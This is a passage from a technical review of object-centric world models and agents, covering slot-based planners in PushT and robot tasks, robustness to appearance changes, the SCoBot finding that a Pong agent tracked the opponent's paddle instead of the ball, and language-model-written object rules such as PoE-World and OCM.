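Their measurements also show that a mask doesn't fully describe what its slot contains. They used linear formulas to estimate positions from each slot separately. Estimates from the slot whose mask covered the block had a correlation of 0.999 with the block's position, and estimates from the background slot had a correlation of 0.884. Someone looking only at the masks would assume that the background slot holds nothing about the block.

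### What made C-JEPA succeed

C-JEPA, the model that Nazirjonov and colleagues adapted, seemed to show that slots could match patches at a fraction of the cost. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, report these success rates in PushT:

| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with patches | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 60.7% |
| Slots with a new predictor | 76.0% |
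| C-JEPA: slots, new predictor and slot masking | 88.7% |

During training, slot masking hides some objects' recent history, leaving only their earliest state, and makes the model predict the rest from the other objects. This is meant to stop the model from predicting each object by continuing its past motion.

C-JEPA's inputs are about 1 per cent of the size of DINO-WM's, and it finished 50 planning attempts in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM. But replacing patches with slots, without changing anything else, lowered planning performance by 31 points, and recovering most of that loss required a new predictor and masking.

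The slots themselves were also poor. C-JEPA gets them from an encoder called VideoSAUR, which in PushT split objects among several slots and mixed them with the background. C-JEPA also received the pusher's own position as a separate input, known as proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested every combination of these ingredients:

| Slots | Position input | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
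|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (SlotContrast) | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| Good (SlotContrast) | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Poor (VideoSAUR) | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Poor (VideoSAUR) | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Good slots alone did about as well as poor slots with both extras. The difference between 84.7 and 85.3 per cent is one attempt out of 150 (three random seeds with 50 goals each). Poor slots alone succeeded in 15 fewer attempts than good slots alone.

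The bottom row explains much of C-JEPA's success. With poor slots, the position input alone didn't help and masking alone lowered the score, but the two together raised it. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut, filling in the hidden history from the supplied position instead of learning how the objects interact. If so, C-JEPA's score reflects information about the pusher that its slots failed to capture, and shouldn't be credited to its object-centric representation.

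Slot quality may not fully explain the good slots' 10-point lead either. The researchers also replaced DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 when they switched from VideoSAUR to SlotContrast. With VideoSAUR, the planner also had to match slots to the goal's slots at every step, which added another possible source of error.

Masking may still be useful in busier scenes. PushT has one pusher and one block, so there are few interactions to learn. Masking raised the accuracy of Nam and colleagues' model from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent on questions about what would have happened in videos of colliding objects if one object had been absent.

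### New colours, sizes and shapes

For the shift tests, Nazirjonov and colleagues trained each model on a task's normal appearance and then changed one thing at a time, with no further training.

| Change | SlotContrast-WM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: colour of an object | Best of the three | Moderate loss | Collapse |
| PushT: colour of the background | Hard | Hard | Worst affected |
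| PushT: shape of the pusher or block | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Cube: colour or size of the cube, colour of the arm | Close to normal | Close to normal | Fairly robust |
| Cube: colour of the floor, camera turned by 5 degrees | Close to normal | Close to normal | Close to the 48% of random actions |

LeWM probably struggles with background changes because its single vector summarises the whole image, and a new floor colour changes most of it. With slots or patches, part of the state can stay the same.

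In PushT, slots helped when only the block's appearance changed, but not when a new shape also changed how it moved. A red T turns the same way as a grey one when the pusher hits it, so a model that still recognises the block can use what it has learned. A square block turns differently, and none of the models had any experience of that.

Maes and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own model, LeWM. In the *stable-worldmodel* tests, they changed one feature of PushT at a time and tested LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier model that, like LeWM, uses one vector. The table gives success rates in per cent.

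| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of the pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

DINO-WM kept nine-tenths of its score when an object changed colour, while LeWM kept less than half. But DINO-WM's score was already so low that it could not fall far, and LeWM still scored slightly higher with a recoloured block. On the same platform, LeWM scored 94 per cent and DINO-WM 92 on goals taken from expert recordings, so the shift tests probably began from harder situations. PLDM's result with a new pusher is a surprising exception to the pattern for shapes, though PLDM failed like the others when the block changed.

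Maes and colleagues also found that LeWM's prediction errors were similar in successful and failed attempts. Measures of prediction quality, like those in the Dyn-O tests, may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent can plan.

### Objects or pretrained features?

SlotContrast-WM may have coped better than LeWM because of its slots, its pretrained features, or both. Sorting the models by these two properties shows which comparisons can separate their effects.

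| | Pretrained features | Features learned from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | SlotContrast-WM | GOLeWM, with no shift tests |
| Whole scene | DINO-WM | LeWM |

SlotContrast-WM uses slots and pretrained features, and LeWM uses neither, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to either one alone. Slots can't explain the gap between DINO-WM and LeWM, because both are scene-level models. The best comparison for judging the effect of slots is between SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM, which both use pretrained features, and their gap is the smallest of the three. Even that gap may overstate the effect, because SlotContrast-WM also has the newer DINOv3 features and a different predictor.

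Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. This is plausible because a network trained on a huge variety of images has been exposed to the same shapes in many colours and under many kinds of light, so it probably gives a red T and a grey T similar features. LeWM's encoder was trained only on images of a grey T, and nothing in its training pushes it to ignore colour.

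Pretraining alone can't explain good planning, though. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a world model that represents each image as one pretrained DINO vector. It succeeded in only 20 per cent of ordinary PushT cases, against 74 per cent for DINO-WM and 88 per cent for LeWM. A single vector may lose the exact positions that planning needs, whereas patches keep them. The contrast between DINO-WM and LeWM therefore involves the form of the state as well as its source.

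The table's top right-hand cell lacks a result for GOLeWM, which has slots but no pretraining, when the colours change. A stable score would be good evidence that slots make a model robust. If the score collapsed as LeWM's did, the case for pretrained features would be much stronger.

The tasks were also unlikely to reveal much benefit from object-level planning, because only two things in each scene mattered. In the Fetch tests, FIOC-WM's advantage appeared only when there were more objects than in training. Nazirjonov and colleagues didn't vary the number of objects, and they list scenes with more objects as future work.

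### Slots against whole scenes in other planners

Donninelli and Panizon compared object-level and scene-level planning in familiar conditions. The comparison is unusually direct because they could plan with either form of the state in the same trained model, GOLeWM, which learns slots and also combines them into one vector for the whole scene.

| Task | Planning with slots | Planning with one vector |
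|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: move through a doorway | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| Reacher: bend an arm into a given pose | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| PushT | 96.1% | 88.1% |
| OGBench-Cube | 92.0% | 71.3% |

The two columns use the same encoder and training data, but each form of the state has its own predictor. Slots helped most with the cube and hardly at all in Reacher, where only the arm moves. Slots may help partly because most of their variation comes from the objects that matter to the task. In PushT, the slots for the pusher and the block accounted for 96 per cent of all the variation, so the planner's distance to the goal depended almost entirely on those two objects.

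But whether slots help a planner depends on how they are trained, and GOLeWM's slots rely heavily on scene-level training. Without the part that predicts the whole-scene vector, the score for planning with slots in PushT fell from 98.3 to 56.0 per cent. A version that learned its slots by reconstructing the image, as many slot models do, scored 81.0 per cent in PushT and 63.9 per cent on the cube task, below GOLeWM's one-vector planner on both.

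Slot-JEPA divides features from V-JEPA 2.1, a network pretrained on video, into slots and predicts how each slot's mask will move. Wen and colleagues trained it to push the T, then tested it with blocks of other shapes.

| Model | T-shaped block | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-JEPA | 92% | 58% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, with patches | 58% | 46% |
| LeWM | 88% | 30% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 28% |

Slot-JEPA did best in both columns. Its 58 per cent success with new shapes is much better than the total failure that Nazirjonov and colleagues saw, but it beat V-JEPA 2.1 by only six cases out of 50. Slot-JEPA also has a memory of earlier movements, which it searches for situations like the present one. When Wen and colleagues replaced this memory with an ordinary predictor, success with new shapes fell to 40 per cent, below the patch model.

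The robot-arm tests are better evidence for slots. The arm completed 58.3 per cent of 108 tasks, such as picking up and placing things, using the memory with patches, and 86.1 per cent using it with slots. The slot version also measured distance to the goal differently, by how far each mask would have to move across the image, so it isn't certain that the division into objects caused the improvement. But that measure requires masks that correspond between the current image and the goal, which plain patches don't provide.

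*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. Its agent, also called Slot-MPC, learns slots from the task's own images and starts each plan from a policy that copies expert demonstrations. It then improves the plan by gradient descent, adjusting the actions to bring the predicted slots closer to those of the goal. The table gives success rates in per cent for four robot tasks, with 50 episodes per task.

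| Version | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack blocks | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Copied policy without planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Planning without the copied policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning by random sampling | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DINO-WM's zeros are weak evidence about patches, because it plans by random sampling and had no demonstrations to start from. Slot-MPC did almost as badly when it planned by sampling, even with the copied policy to guide it. The second row, where one vector replaces the slots, is more informative. Success barely changed for the button and the lever, but it halved at stacking and nearly disappeared for the nut, the two tasks in which the robot has to bring one object to another. Since the copied policy does nearly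 as well without planning, most of the benefit of slots probably comes from giving the policy separate objects to work with, as it seemed to in the FIOC-WM tests.

Spieler and colleagues claim strong zero-shot generalisation for Slot-MPC. However, the training recordings and the tests both used the same objects in random positions, so nobody has yet shown how well the model works with a new colour, shape or number of objects.

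## Finding an agent's mistake by reading its objects: Pong and other Atari games

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives one clear case. The researchers read the rules of an agent that played Pong, found that it relied on the wrong object, and corrected it. Their agents choose each action from a description of the objects on screen without predicting what will happen next, so they are policies rather than world models. The case still bears on world models because it tests whether people can use what they understand of an agent's rules.

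### From objects to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that makes every decision depend only on quantities people can understand. Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) have two such stages.

The first is a list of objects, with each one's type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tool that produces this list. The tool reads the objects from the emulated console's memory, so the list the agent gets is almost perfect.

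In the second stage, hand-written functions turn the list into relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. PPO trains a small neural network to choose actions based on these relations. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, one branch steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left-hand flag.

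The decision trees depend heavily on the relations people supply. Without these relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse in only one. A tree that tests one number at a time can't easily work out a distance from two positions, but a network can.

### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The first to 21 points wins. An agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. A SCoBot trained on the ordinary game averaged 17.2, slightly better than the 16.4 of a pixel-based PPO agent.

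When the researchers read the SCoBot's tree, they found that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. They then looked more closely at the opponent and noticed that it follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

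To check this interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBot and the pixel-based agent fell to about the level of random play, so the pixel-based agent had the same fault. This was not apparent from its importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's decision, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they should for a good player.

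The correction was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent without it.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from pixels | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot with every object | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Plays successfully |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

(The researchers plot the scores against the invisible opponent but give no figures for them.)

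The last SCoBot was bound to pass this test because its object list never includes the opponent, which makes the two versions of the game look identical to it. Its score of 17.5 in ordinary Pong is more informative, since it shows that the agent could learn to play well from the ball alone.

Reading the tree revealed only part of the problem. A rule about the distance between the two paddles is odd, but it could be part of a clever strategy. The researchers had to find out how the opponent moves and then run an experiment, which they chose based on the tree.

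They also used the object list to correct agents in other games. The results were mixed, since people can misjudge what an agent needs even when they can read everything it uses. In *Kangaroo*, agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys for points instead of climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. An extra reward for moving towards the baby led the SCoBot to complete the level, and its score rose from 2,777 to 4,050. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. In *Boxing*, the SCoBot scored 69.0 with human guidance and 97.1 without it.

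### Changing the game

HackAtari, the collection of altered Atari games that supplied the Pong variants, has since grown to more than 224 variations on 33 games. It alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, but it breaks the correlation between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's.

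*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports scores before and after such changes, without training the agents further. IMPALA, in the table below, is also model-free and learns from pixels, but its network is more complex than those of the other pixel-based agents in the study. The human players were not experts.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
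|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *Boxing*: player's figure turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |

The *Kangaroo* result fits what Delfosse and colleagues saw. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has no useful behavior left once the monkeys are gone, even though the path to the baby is now safe.

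The comparison with people is imperfect because they could keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks were fixed. The 128 participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played the altered game for another 15. Some of their improvement may therefore be due to practice, but that can't explain why the agents' performance collapsed.

Object-based agents did better on the whole. Colour changes hardly affected them, presumably because the object mapping still recognised everything. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games used for the human comparison. But under most gameplay changes, every kind of object-based agent lost much of its score. The researchers conclude that object-centricity helps but is "insufficient for robust generalization to simpler tasks".

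### An accurate list and a bad policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) directly compared several kinds of "object-based" input. They trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with six forms of input. Four were pictures with the background removed, which they call masks, and another was a list of object properties much like the one SCoBots start from.

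| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects as they appear, on a blank background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| A white box for each object | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| A box coloured by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate picture for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

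The agent with the most readable input did worst. It received the ball's position, correctly labelled, on every frame, but lost every point once the opponent's paddle no longer indicated where the ball was. A person who inspected only the input list would have found no error, because the fault lay in how the policy used the list.

Blüml and colleagues think the masks worked because of the image network that processes them. Such networks favour nearby things, and the ball touches the agent's paddle. In a list, the ball and the opponent are two rows of numbers, and neither is a more natural guide. This explanation is plausible, but Pong has very little background to remove, so it's surprising that removing it raised the lazy-enemy score from −4.4 to 20. The scores for three of the masks also varied widely between runs (from −2 to 20 for the white boxes), which suggests that some of those agents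 learned the shortcut and others didn't.

Masks can also remove something the agent needs. In *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane along a river, the masks hid the river. Agents with and without masks scored about 8,000 in the ordinary game. When the researchers changed the river's course, the agent without masks still scored 6,689, but the masked agents all fell below 3,000. The masked agents may have memorised where the banks were.

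A more recent experiment suggests that the form of the list matters a great deal. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's position on the screen with its position relative to the player:

$$\Delta p^{\,i} = p^{\,i} - p^{\,\text{player}}$$

Suppose the player is at row 1, column 0, and a cauldron worth points is at row 1, column 5. The cauldron's relative position is (0, 5). If the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), the relative position is still (0, 5), so an agent that has learned to go right in one place will go right in the other. Marom and Rosman used the same idea in their deictic rules for Sokoban.

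Across 13 Atari games, with scores scaled so that a human gets 1, a transformer policy that took a list of objects as input scored 0.54 with screen positions and 1.10 with relative ones. A pixel-based agent scored 0.69, so the object list outperformed pixels only when it used relative positions. On the HackAtari variations, the object-based agent's score fell by 4 per cent with relative positions and by 30 per cent with screen positions.

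The 4 per cent loss is well below the SCoBots' 20 per cent in the earlier tests, but relative positions wouldn't by themselves prevent the Pong mistake. The faulty SCoBot relied on the opponent's height relative to the player's paddle, and this format supplies that number directly.

### The same correlation in a world model

World models can learn the same false connection. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes COMET, a program that tries to recover a game's rules as short equations. It first finds which memory cell holds each property of an object, then searches for a formula that predicts how that cell changes. In Pong, the formula for the ball's height at the next step is its current height plus its vertical speed. A language model then labels the variables, so a reader sees "vertical speed" next to the number of a memory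 cell.

COMET learned from one game of about 8,000 steps, played by a person. Its equations described the ball's motion correctly but had the opponent's paddle moving at the ball's vertical speed. In the real game, the paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. The two rules nearly always agree, and COMET's search favors the simpler one. The researchers could see the error in the equations, although they already knew how the opponent behaves.

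Dillies and colleagues propose to let COMET catch such errors by intervening in the game. Suppose the ball is well above the opponent's paddle and rising, and COMET reverses the ball's direction. Under the learned rule, the paddle should turn downwards at once, but in the game it keeps going up until the ball has passed it. The researchers made some interventions by hand to check their variables, but COMET doesn't yet use interventions to correct its rules. It also needs access to the game's memory, and a robot in the real world has no equivalent.

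The effect of the wrong rule depends on how the agent uses the model. A planner could still return the ball against a lazy enemy, because the rules for the ball and its own paddle are correct, but it would be worse at choosing shots that get past the opponent. A policy trained on imagined games, like DreamerV3's, could learn the old shortcut even from a world model with no errors, because the ball and the opponent will move together in those games too.

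A good test would therefore examine the world model separately from the policy. Researchers could train an object-centric and a scene-level model on the same recordings of ordinary Pong, freeze both, and start them from positions where the opponent is far from the ball's height. They would compare the predicted path of each object with the real one. Before seeing the results, a reader would mark the rules likely to fail. The reader would correct those rules, and the agent would plan again without retraining. If its score against the lazy enemy rose, the readable model would have been useful in the same way as the SCoBot's tree.

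Parts of this already exist. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the frozen world models of five agents and found that agents can play well with poor models. This mismatch was common across 26 Atari games, so a high score is not evidence that an agent's world model is accurate. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games in a form researchers can edit directly, which should make altered versions easier to produce.

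### Could an outsider have found it?

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong mistake in an agent they had built themselves. They didn't give the tree to anyone else, so nobody knows how often an outsider would notice the problem, or how many harmless rules they would report as mistakes. Studies in this field usually lack such tests. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says that advocates of concept bottlenecks promise interpretability but "rarely test this in human studies".

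Researchers have measured people's understanding of an agent in several ways. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants saw explanations based on a causal model and then predicted the agent's next action. Half of the eight questions involved behaviour they hadn't seen before, which made them harder to answer from memory alone. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used *Pacman* agents that each focused mainly on one kind of object, such as ghosts or power pills. Participants earned a point only if they picked that object and no other. The study for *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) comes closest to debugging, because non-experts had to identify what had caused an agent to fail.

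Any of these measures would suit the Pong tree. Participants could predict the SCoBot's next move with the ball and the opponent at different heights, or name the object it relies on. A control group would get the same list of objects without the tree, to show how much a readable policy helps beyond a readable input.

One study gives some reason to expect modest results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent attended to, another saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation.

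## Object rules written by language models as code or text

COMET found its equations for Pong by search and used a language model only to label the variables. In *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules as short Python programs about objects. People can read these programs, and nobody has to list in advance which conditions matter for each action. But it is hard to tell whether the language model worked out the rules from the recorded play or had already learned them from text about a famous game.

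### Hundreds of small programs

PoE-World starts from OCAtari's object lists. A person records a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. The system describes short stretches of the demonstration in text, for example that the player touched a ladder and began to move upwards. It prompts GPT-4o for possible causes of each change, then for a program that expresses each cause. Every program sets one attribute of one type of object.

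One of the published programs comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs around underground rooms full of traps. In plain words, it reads:

```
if the action is "do nothing":
    for each player:
        if the player is touching a conveyor belt:
            set the player's horizontal velocity to -1
```

The program names a single value, but PoE-World converts it into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on −1 and a little on every other value. If the condition is false, all values get the same probability. The system then multiplies the distributions together:

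$$P(v) \propto \prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $v$ is a possible value of the attribute, $p_i(v)$ is the probability that program $i$ gives it, and $\theta_i$ is that program's weight.

Suppose a second program sets the velocity to 0 whenever the action is "do nothing". The player is on a conveyor belt, so the two programs predict different velocities. Let the conveyor program have a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1.

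| Velocity | Conveyor program | Stand-still program | Product, with weights | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.064 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.11 |
| +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, −1 and 0 would tie at 0.47 each. On ordinary ground, the conveyor program gives every value the same probability, so it multiplies each row by the same number and has no effect.

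PoE-World chooses the program weights that make the observed frames most probable, deletes programs with weights below 0.01, and repeats this as it collects new gameplay. Like the schemas for Breakout, the programs represent different causes separately, but their weighted product can also represent randomness and tolerate some bad rules.

The system also learns a few constraints that exclude impossible scenes. For example, the feet of a player on a conveyor belt must be level with the top of the belt. Without these constraints, the agent succeeded in two of nine attempts at *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of five, although the accuracy of its next-frame predictions hardly changed.

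### Three balls and a rebuilt room

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the agent on *Pong*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and an altered version of each. The altered *Pong* has three balls and three opponents. The altered *Montezuma's Revenge* has a new layout with more ladders and skulls to jump over. On the altered versions, the agent started with the programs it had learned from the demonstration of the original game.

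Pong scores are again differences in points, and 100 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* means that the agent reached the first key.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Altered *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
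| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

WorldCoder is the most useful comparison for PoE-World because it received the same kind of object list and used the same planner, but had a language model write one program for the whole game. Its program for *Montezuma's Revenge* was under 100 lines, let the player fly, and included bullets that the game doesn't have. PoE-World's programs ran to more than 4,000 lines and described platforms and ladders correctly. So the gain came from splitting up the rules, and an object list with a planner was not enough to produce it.

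A score of −12.3 in Pong means losing by about 21 points to 9. The scores of 100 in *Montezuma's Revenge* are probably the best of several attempts with each model, because individual attempts succeeded only five times in nine on the original game and four times in nine on the altered version. The researchers call the transfer zero-shot, but their agents could play for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation and revise their programs as they went, so "few-shot" is a safer description.

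Two other groups have since run PoE-World, with less favourable results. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which writes a single longer program. They held down one button for several frames and checked whether each model predicted the player's exact final position. For the actions their agent chose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World was right 0.3 per cent of the time and their own method 48.7 per cent. The agent still completed five of eight subgoals with either model, and it did no better when it could look ahead in the real game. PoE-World's own planner didn't finish within the time allowed, so the comparison tests PoE-World's predictions and not the full system.

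In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested PoE-World in Pong, where it scored −17. Their own method scored 18 using OCAtari's object lists and no world model. In this method, a language model writes the policy directly. An early version of the policy moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After receiving a record of that game, the language model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five steps later, which raised the score from −8 to 18. In this simple game, a readable policy worked much better than planning with a readable world model.

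### Objects as Python classes

Programs can also describe objects for a language model to consult while it plays. In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the agent, called OCM, keeps two collections of Python code. The first, object knowledge, consists of classes that record an object's properties and behavior, such as that a closed container must be opened before anyone can take something out. The second, procedure knowledge, consists of short files about how to do things, each of which must use the object classes.

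After every task, OCM reviews what happened and lists the lessons to keep. It looks up related existing code, then writes new classes and procedures or replaces old ones. Before saving, it runs every procedure file against the revised classes and tries again if one crashes. During the next task, the language model gets an index of the code and can request specific parts.

In one example, OCM had to make pink glazed terracotta in PlanCraft, a set of tasks based on Minecraft recipes. It succeeded by surrounding pink dye with terracotta and then smelting the pink terracotta this produced. Afterwards it wrote a class for pink terracotta containing its exact recipe, a second class stating that pink terracotta can be smelted, and a procedure for spotting wrong or missing ingredients.

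The researchers compared OCM with other agents that used the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini. ScienceWorld tasks are simple science experiments described in text, and ALFWorld tasks are household chores. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Agent and what it keeps | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: nothing | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Reflexion: notes for one retry of the same task | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 |
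| AWM: successful sequences of steps | 33.6 | 37.3 | 29.9 |
| ExpeL: lessons in ordinary language | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 |
| WorldCoder: programs for changes and rewards | 24.2 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| OCM: object classes and procedures | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 |

OCM came first on two of the three benchmarks, but by about two tasks out of 149 in ScienceWorld and three out of 117 in PlanCraft. Its lead in ScienceWorld is clearer in average reward (57.7 against 52.3 for ExpeL), which gives credit for partial success. It also attempted the fewest impossible actions on both benchmarks.

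In ALFWorld, ExpeL's plain-language lessons beat OCM by 18 points. The researchers argue that object knowledge helps most when success depends on explicit mechanisms, such as heating a substance or combining ingredients. Household chores follow familiar routines, so a written tip may be enough.

The kind of task may explain OCM's weak result, but rules about objects can help in ALFWorld too. The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) learned from cooling bread, and then lettuce, that an item gets cold only if the agent is holding it in front of an open fridge. It later used this rule to complete a task that required a cool mug. OCM's result may therefore have more to do with which rules it wrote, or how it used them, than with the kind of task.

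Removing parts of OCM in PlanCraft measures more directly what the objects contribute. Without object knowledge, success fell from 49.6 to 44.4 per cent, a difference of six tasks. Without the check that all the code still runs, it fell to 39.3 per cent, so keeping broken code out of the collection seems to have mattered more than the object knowledge.

All the agents except ReAct and Reflexion, which carry nothing over between tasks, learned while working through the test tasks. These results therefore concern new tasks in a familiar kind of environment, and don't show whether classes written for ScienceWorld would help in ALFWorld.

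### A new goal in the same rooms

A short rule about objects can also define the goal. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) use such rules, written by people rather than by a language model. Their model, NeSy-WM, uses DreamerV3's latent state to predict what will happen, but computes reward only from a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates or the positions of the boxes in Sokoban.

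A network estimates those properties from the latent state, and the reward rule does the rest:

$$P(r = 1) = \sum_{s} P(r = 1 \mid s)\, P(s \mid \text{latent state})$$

Here $s$ is one possible set of property values. Suppose the goal is at column 7, row 2, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to column 7 and 0.8 to row 2, so the predicted chance of a reward is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A person can move the goal to column 2, row 7 by changing two numbers in the rule. DreamerV3 uses a learned reward network instead, which would need retraining.

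Tamassia and colleagues trained agents to reach the centre of the top-right room in grids and 3D scenes with four rooms, then moved the goal to the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, they moved the target squares for the boxes. With no further training, tree search in the world model NeSy-WM solved 75.6 per cent of the test tasks. The same search in a perfect simulator solved 79.3 per cent, so most of the failures probably came from the search rather than the model. The search rarely reached distant goals in the large grid and never did in the large 3D scene.

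The researchers also trained new policies entirely inside the models. NeSy-WM adapted to all five environments almost at once, while DreamerV3 nearly always failed, even after the researchers recalculated the rewards in its stored experience for the new goal. The comparison isn't quite even, because NeSy-WM had received the true coordinates during training. But a version without them still adapted in four of the five environments, so the form of the reward function seems to help on its own.

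This is transfer to new goals within one environment, where the walls and the effects of actions stay the same. The new goal must be expressible in the properties that people chose beforehand. For example, a model that tracks only coordinates can't represent the goal of facing north.

New physics requires new transition rules as well. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise walls, lava, doors and other objects in images, and combined it with a complete set of hand-written rules. One test environment had three times as much lava, and another had a door that opened and closed at every step and crushed anyone standing in it. Their model planned more reliably than LeWM in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For a change like the door, though, a person replaces the old rules with the correct new ones,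 so the agent transfers its ability to recognise objects but doesn't have to discover how the door works.

### Did the language model already know the game?

Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge* are famous, so GPT-4o's training text probably described both. PoE-World's object lists also use revealing names such as "skull", "rope" and "ladder". A language model could propose that skulls kill and ladders can be climbed without learning anything from the demonstration. The altered games don't rule this out, because their skulls and ladders behave as before. The same question applies on a smaller scale to MEAD's word vectors.

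Researchers have tried several ways to separate what a language model remembers from what it learns, and the simplest is to rename objects and environments. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) replaced meaningful names with less informative labels, and performance fell in every environment, so the language model had evidently relied on the names for part of its world model.

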